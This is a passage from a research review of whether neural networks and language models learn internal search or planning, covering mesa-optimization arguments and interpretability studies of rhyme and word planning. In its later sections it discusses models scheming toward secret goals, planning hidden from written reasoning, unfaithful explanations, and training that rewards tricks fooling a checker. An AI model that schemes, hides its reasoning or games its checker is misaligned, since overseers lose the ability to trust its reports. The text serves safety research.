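Hubinger and colleagues expected training to produce internal search mainly where tasks are varied. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates that remain. Suppose training has P bits to spend, and the network will face N situations that each need a completely different policy. Training can spread its bits evenly, so that each situation gets P/N. Alternatively, it can first spend f(x) bits on a search procedure that contributes x bits of its own whenever it runs. Each situation then gets

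$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose training has P bits of optimization to divide equally among N situations, and can use f(x) of those bits to build a search procedure that contributes x bits in every situation. Building the procedure gives each situation more optimization than tuning alone if N is greater than f(x)/x. For example, suppose P is 1,000 and a procedure that contributes 10 bits takes 400 to build. With 10 situations, tuning alone gives each one 100 bits, while building the procedure gives each one 70, made up of 60 from tuning and 10 from search. With 100 situations, tuning alone gives each one 10 bits and building the procedure gives each one 16. The two approaches are equal at 40 situations.

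Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, one of which is that the situations have nothing in common. A rule that a chess network learns in one position helps in thousands of others, so tuned rules are useful in far more situations than the model assumes.

Their other main argument is about compactness. Listing every turn of the route through a very long maze takes a lot of information, whereas a general procedure for solving mazes is short. If training favors compact solutions strongly enough, it might find the general procedure even though it used only one maze. This works only if the task has some structure to exploit, so it doesn't apply to a network that has to memorize random labels.

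Hubinger and colleagues also expected search to be more likely in networks that can store intermediate results, because these have more time to finish a computation. They expected a penalty on running time to make search less likely, because it rewards working out rules in advance. Gradient descent might also fail to reach a search procedure that would perform well, because it improves a network in small steps and half a search procedure may be useless. They also suggested that a system that predicts people may need machinery for reasoning about goals and plans, which it could then use to make its own plans. This applies to language models, which learn from text that people wrote.

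The Sokoban network meets most of these conditions. Its levels vary, it carries state from one step to the next, and it has only 1.3 million parameters to handle all the levels. The effect of size alone is harder to predict. A larger network can represent more complicated algorithms, including search, but it can also store more rules of thumb, so it has less need to compress them.

### Search has to earn its computing time

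Vendrov gave the main counterargument in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). He thinks the argument from compactness uses the wrong measure of simplicity. The usual measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that performs the task, however long that program takes to run. By this measure, one of the simplest ways to sort a deck of cards is to keep shuffling until the cards are in order.

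A neural network has a fixed amount of computation in each forward pass, and training looks for the parameters that give the best results within that limit. Vendrov imagines a limit of 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. A network that uses part of this computation to compare candidates has less left for a better policy. Vendrov doubts that gradient descent favours short programs strongly enough to make up for this. Some readers disagreed, arguing that simpler behaviours correspond to more parameter settings, so training is more likely to find them.

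Vendrov makes an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as randomized mazes, where a network has no shortcut that would beat search. Sokoban is close to this exception, so both sides could have predicted that a Sokoban network would learn to plan, and the discovery does little to settle their disagreement. Leela is a slightly better test because chess has many regularities. Leela combines learned patterns with limited look-ahead in some tactical positions, which looks more like what Vendrov would expect.

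Vendrov also says that his argument covers only search, meaning a process that evaluates several candidates and returns the best. It doesn't cover control, such as a thermostat comparing the current temperature with the desired one and acting on the difference, without considering alternatives. He thinks gradient descent might well produce networks that do something like this at several levels, with internal representations of the outcomes they steer towards. He suspects that such networks would fail less catastrophically than equally capable networks that search, but acknowledges that either kind could be lethal if capable enough.

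Part of the disagreement is about the word "search". The alignment researcher John Wentworth defines a search process as one that takes any problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it, whether or not it lists many candidates. People solving hard problems spend most of their time on subproblems and analogies, and Wentworth counts this as search. Vendrov considers it "not very search-like", because a person may evaluate only a few dozen possibilities directly. But a machine that solved unfamiliar problems as people do would be just as worrying whether or not it was called search, so Vendrov's argument is less reassuring than his title suggests.

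One researcher raised a blunter objection while discussing a proposal to make AI systems safe by finding their internal search and replacing its objective. He said that retargetable search is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, so he thought it unlikely before considering the evidence, and he found the arguments for it too weak to raise its probability much. A network that can do 10¹⁵ operations can't examine 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or even a million, but then its success would depend mostly on how good the proposed plans were.

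Another participant replied that choosing among plans still helps a lot. If the quality of the proposed plans follows a bell curve and the network can judge it perfectly, the best of 10 plans is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. The gain is smaller when the network's judgement is less reliable. This is a good reason to expect capable systems to compare plans to some extent, but it doesn't show that developers could control such a system by replacing its objective. If the part that proposes plans had learned habits suited to the old objective, those habits would remain.

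### Can a system solve new problems without aiming at outcomes?

*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024), which the alignment researcher Gillen co-wrote, starts instead from what people will want AI systems to do, such as scientific projects on the scale of curing cancer. It then considers what a system would have to be like to do them.

Nobody can write down the steps for curing cancer, so people have to specify the task by its outcome. A system given this task will meet obstacles that nobody foresaw. It can't have memorized a strategy for each one, because there is no limit to how many there could be. It must work out new strategies and have some way to recognize which of them lead to the outcome. Gillen's report concludes that such a system will be approximately consequentialist, meaning that its behaviour is well described as choosing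 actions for what they bring about.

It defines a consequentialist goal as one whose success depends only on the state of the world that results. If G is success, S the future state and A the earlier actions, we can write this as

$$\Pr(G \mid S, A) = \Pr(G \mid S)$$

We can judge whether the goal was met by checking whether the patient is free of cancer and otherwise unharmed, without knowing how the treatment was found. A rule such as "always act kindly" doesn't fit this definition, because it restricts the actions themselves.

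This argument doesn't depend on how gradient descent works, so Vendrov's objection doesn't apply to it. It is also compatible with a system that steers towards outcomes without comparing many plans. Its weakest point is the word "new", because habits can be enough to solve a new problem that resembles old ones. The CoinRun agent got through levels it had never seen in this way. Familiar methods in new combinations may also overcome some scientific obstacles. The argument is convincing for a project that keeps producing problems unlike anything in training, but much less so for a system that handles large amounts of fairly routine work.

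### A rhyme chosen in advance

Language models are the obvious place to look for planning in more general systems. They produce text one token at a time, so a model could start the second line of a rhyming couplet without planning how it would end, and choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, expected to find this improvisation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

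To see how the model produced "rabbit", the researchers built a stand-in for the model from 30 million simpler features, much like those that Lin's team found in Leela, and traced which features had contributed to the word. Some of the important ones were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

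They then altered these features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line ending in "a powerful habit". When they added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, it wrote a line that led up to "green". Making the same changes at other positions in the text had no effect on the last word.

The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which set up the comparison with a rabbit. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end the line with that word in 70% of cases. For example, with the "green" feature added, the model followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

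This is good evidence for the equivalent of step 1, since the model represents a later word and uses it to choose earlier ones. It gives some support to step 2, because two candidates were active at once. But the experiments don't show the model working out a line for each candidate and comparing the results. As far as we know, the model could have chosen "rabbit" just because that word's features were stronger.

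The "green" experiment also gives a small example of a replaceable target. The part of the model that writes towards a word still worked when researchers gave it a different word, even one that didn't rhyme. But the target was for a single line, and the model had chosen the original word to suit the request for a couplet. Replacing it gives little evidence about why the model writes rhyming poems when asked.

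The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either their stand-in for the model missed some of these features or the model doesn't always plan. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are the successes.

### Does planning grow with size?

Several groups have since looked for planning in open-weight models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for planning. A representation of a later word must cause the model both to write that word (forward planning) and to prepare for it in the words that come before (backward planning). As with the chess network, a successful probe isn't enough to show planning, because a probe could also predict the later output of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, which takes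 no planning.

Their simplest test requires planning only one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant", a model must first write "an". They tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All were good at choosing "a" where it was correct, but only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. The two smallest always chose "a".

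The models that made mistakes had often computed the information they needed to avoid them. When a prompt described five dogs, four of which had left, some models calculated that one remained but still wrote "there are 1 dog". As in Leela's forgotten puzzles, a network can compute something without using it where it would help.

The researchers next altered features for the planned word. Removing them made the models that had succeeded choose "an" less often, and multiplying them by five corrected many of the failures. The effect was much weaker when the researchers prevented these features from acting through other features. So the feature for "accountant" favours "an" partly by activating other features.

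The models planned less when writing couplets. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines, and the largest model's second line rhymed about 60% of the time. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models switch to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. The words before the rhyme changed too, but the changes did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. Near the end of the second line, the models seemed to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. Some circuits in the largest model contained features for a particular word before it appeared, but these seemed to prepare short phrases, such as "in the night", rather than whole lines.

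Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They collected first lines that rhyme with, say, "sick" and others that rhyme with "pain", and averaged the model's activations near the end of each set. The difference between the two averages gives a steering vector:

$$s = 1.5\,\big(\bar{x}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{sick}}\big)$$

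Adding this vector at a single position in a "sick" poem should make the model rhyme with "pain". Adding it at the last word of the first line worked in every model, though less well in some of the models that were worst at rhyming. One model followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards the sound in "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead.

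That result alone could occur without planning. If a model looks back at the first line to find a rhyme, as Hanna and Ameisen describe, changing how it represents that line's last word will change the rhyme. So Maar and colleagues also tested the words in between. They removed the first line and the final word of the second, then asked the model to complete what was left. It produced the intended kind of rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words had prepared for it. This was true of every model, and also of lines written under steering. The models also changed "a" to "an", or the reverse, when the researchers steered them towards a different answer to a question.

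These two studies agree that planning is stronger in larger models. They disagree about whether the models prepare for a rhyme several words ahead, and their different methods may explain part of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen altered only features they could identify as rhyme features, and they say their method misses many of these. Maar and colleagues' vectors capture any average difference between the two sets of lines, so using them probably changes more of the plan, if there is one, but may also change other things.

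Results from the smallest models are mostly negative. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and nothing inside it met their criteria for planning. Features for "habit" mattered only just before that word. But the same model did sometimes plan on short programming tasks. One task was to sort a list by the second item in each entry. There, a feature for a "1" that the model would write eight tokens later influenced its choice of a comma. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead and its program failed.

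In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested whether the line break matters in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Altering features for a rhyme word affected the rhyme only at or just before the end of the prompt, next to where the model would write the word. Strengthening such a feature at the line break, when the model still had the whole line to write, usually made the model begin the line with that word, without changing the rhyme.

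Those tests depended on finding the right features, so Jacopin also ran one that didn't. He replaced everything the model had stored at the line break, in every layer, with what it stored there for a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, so what the model stores at the line break has at most a tiny effect on the rhyme. But the model could still look back at the last word of the previous line, which Jacopin hadn't altered, so the test doesn't exclude every kind of planning. The result is also consistent with Maar and colleagues' finding that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. Jacopin presents his result as limiting where the Haiku finding applies, not as refuting it.

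| Study | Models | Signs of planning | Negative results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Added word ends the line in 70% of cases in a 25-poem sample | Planned words found in only about half of poems |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | "An" before a planned noun, reliably only at 14 billion | Little preparation for rhymes in couplets |
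| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion | Earlier words prepare for the rhyme in every model | Weaker in small models; line break matters in only a few |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Some plans in short programs | Improvises the carrot couplet |
| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion | None found at the line break | Replacing all stored information there almost never changes the rhyme |

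Size does seem to increase planning within this range, although the models also differ in their training. The plans are short, a few words or one line of verse, whereas the Sokoban network's plans can cover 50 moves. These studies don't show how much planning happens in the largest current models, since the largest open model studied has 32 billion parameters.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model learns to plan only after it has used up simpler ways of improving its predictions. This is close to Vendrov's view that search has to be worth the resources it uses. They also think models learn to plan separately for different tasks, as planning becomes worthwhile for each one. That would explain why one model can plan for the word "accountant" but not for a rhyme, and why Gemma 2 2B plans in some programs but improvises in others. If they are right, larger models may learn more and more task-specific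 ways of planning without ever learning the single general search procedure that step 6 requires.

### Searching in writing

As Millidge recognized, a language model's search can extend over many forward passes. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. To find out why a program crashes, for example, such a model can write down a possible cause, work through what would follow, and try another cause if the result doesn't match the error message. This is search in the sense of step 2, because the model generates candidates, tests them and chooses one, even if no single pass compares candidates.

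This weakens Vendrov's argument as it did Millidge's. A model limited to 50 sequential steps per token can carry out 50,000 by writing 1,000 tokens, although everything has to pass through one written token at a time. Maar and colleagues cite sceptics who similarly argue that a system that spends the same time on every token can't be reasoning in a principled way. That may be true of a single token, but a model can write more tokens when a problem is harder. The written text also works as the kind of memory that Hubinger and colleagues expected to favour search.

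Developers can then train the model on the results. In a simple form of this training, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and a checker gives each a reward, R, based on the final answer. Gradient descent changes the parameters θ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(R - b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $y_t$ is a token in the attempt, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, π is the probability the model gives that token, and b is the average reward. If 3 of 10 attempts are correct and each correct one earns 1 point, b is 0.3. Every token in a correct attempt gets a weight of 0.7, which makes it more likely, and every token in a wrong attempt gets a weight of −0.3.

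If checking its work or dropping a bad idea helps the model succeed, it will learn to do these things more often. Training reinforces a lucky guess, or a trick that fools the checker, as much as sound reasoning. Over many rounds of training, the model may also learn to propose a good plan straight away where it once had to try several. AlphaZero's policy network improved in a similar way by learning from the results of tree search. Such training can therefore reduce the search a model needs on familiar problems while making it better at searching on new ones.

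Training a model on its own attempts might also encourage planning inside the forward pass. When a model first learns to predict text, it always sees the correct earlier words. If it fails to plan for "accountant" and predicts "a", the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the mistake doesn't affect later predictions. A model that learns from its own attempts has to continue from its mistakes. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that such models may therefore face more pressure to plan. The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect. Maar and colleagues found stronger planning in instruction-tuned models, and Nainani and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved planning already present in Gemma 2 2B. Neither study isolates the effect of learning from one's own attempts.

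People can read a model's written plans, so those plans should be easier to supervise than plans hidden in activations. Hanna and Ameisen mention earlier work in which researchers caught models scheming, meaning pursuing secret goals, by reading their written reasoning. They worry that a model that could plan well inside a forward pass might scheme without leaving written evidence.

Written reasoning can also misrepresent how a model reached its answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. Asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. In other experiments that Maar and colleagues cite, researchers biased models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified those answers. In such cases, the written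 steps look like a search, although the answer was settled in advance.

### One goal, or a new one for each task?

The immediate goal of a written search usually comes from the user. The same model can look for a bug or plan a menu, depending on the request. Its search is much easier to retarget than Leela's appears to be, since the user only has to type something different. For most purposes this is reassuring, because someone who knows what they want writes the objective in plain language.

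But something in the model also determines how it interprets the request, which subproblems it works on and when it treats the job as finished. The researchers who discussed replacing a system's objective ran into this problem when they imagined a system that calls a general search procedure many times, each time with a new subproblem. One of them, who had assumed that a mesa-optimizer has a single built-in objective, asked what such a system's mesa-objective would be. A defender of the proposal answered that developers should target the outermost call, which sets the overall problem. We need to know that call's objective for step 5, and it may not appear anywhere in the text.

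Gillen's argument from competence doesn't settle what a more capable system would search for. Critics of the argument distinguish a system that works towards one fixed goal in every context from one that can work towards different goals depending on the context. Being very good at research seems to require only the second. For example, a skilled engineer can design a bridge when that is the job without trying to build bridges in every other situation.

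One reply is that context-dependent goals are unstable. A person who doesn't care about money on Tuesdays, and so ignores free money that day, will regret it on Wednesday and try to change the habit. A system with long-term projects would likewise have a reason to remove any goals that interfered with them. This is plausible for a system that keeps its projects over time and can change itself. It applies much less to a model that starts each conversation afresh, because a model planning a menu has no unfinished bug hunt from another conversation to protect.

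The smaller networks in earlier sections suggest that training doesn't quickly remove such inconsistencies. Leela's tendency toward cautious moves overrides its look-ahead in some positions, and the maze-solving mouse heads for the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. But neither network can notice or act on a conflict between its goals, so they are weak evidence about systems that can.

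Training on many tasks could also create a common goal that nobody intended. As long as every checker measures the right thing, a model trained on checkers' scores earns the same reward whether it aims to do what the user wants or to satisfy the checker. The red-door example has the same problem, but here one goal stays the same across tasks while what the user wants changes. That could favor the goal of satisfying the checker if, as Hubinger and colleagues expect, training prefers simple solutions. It doesn't make that goal likely, because the model also has to understand each request to succeed. To tell the two goals apart, researchers would need tasks where the checker is wrong and the model has a way to find out.

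### How much carries over from the games?

The game results are a poor guide to how a language model writes a single word. Ordinary text has many regularities that Sokoban lacks, and during pretraining a model's mistakes don't affect the text it sees next. These differences may explain why the small Sokoban network plans dozens of moves ahead, while language models a thousand times its size struggle to plan one line of a poem.

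Game-playing networks are a better guide to language models that also learn by attempting long tasks and receiving a reward for the outcome. These models' actions affect the situations they face later, and on problems such as debugging an unfamiliar program, rules of thumb often aren't enough. The conditions that Hubinger and colleagues listed and Vendrov's exception both suggest more search in these models than in ordinary text predictors. Because the same model works on code, science and everyday requests, what it learns about searching might apply across all of them, as step 6 requires. The game results can't show whether this happens, since each network learned only one game.

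The methods may be harder to transfer than the conclusions. Jenner's team could look on the h4 square for traces of a future rook move there, and Lindsey's team could look for a rhyme at the end of a line. A plan for a week of programming has no such obvious location. Part of it may be in the model's notes, part in files it has saved and part in activations that each forward pass recomputes, so a test of only one forward pass could miss most of it.
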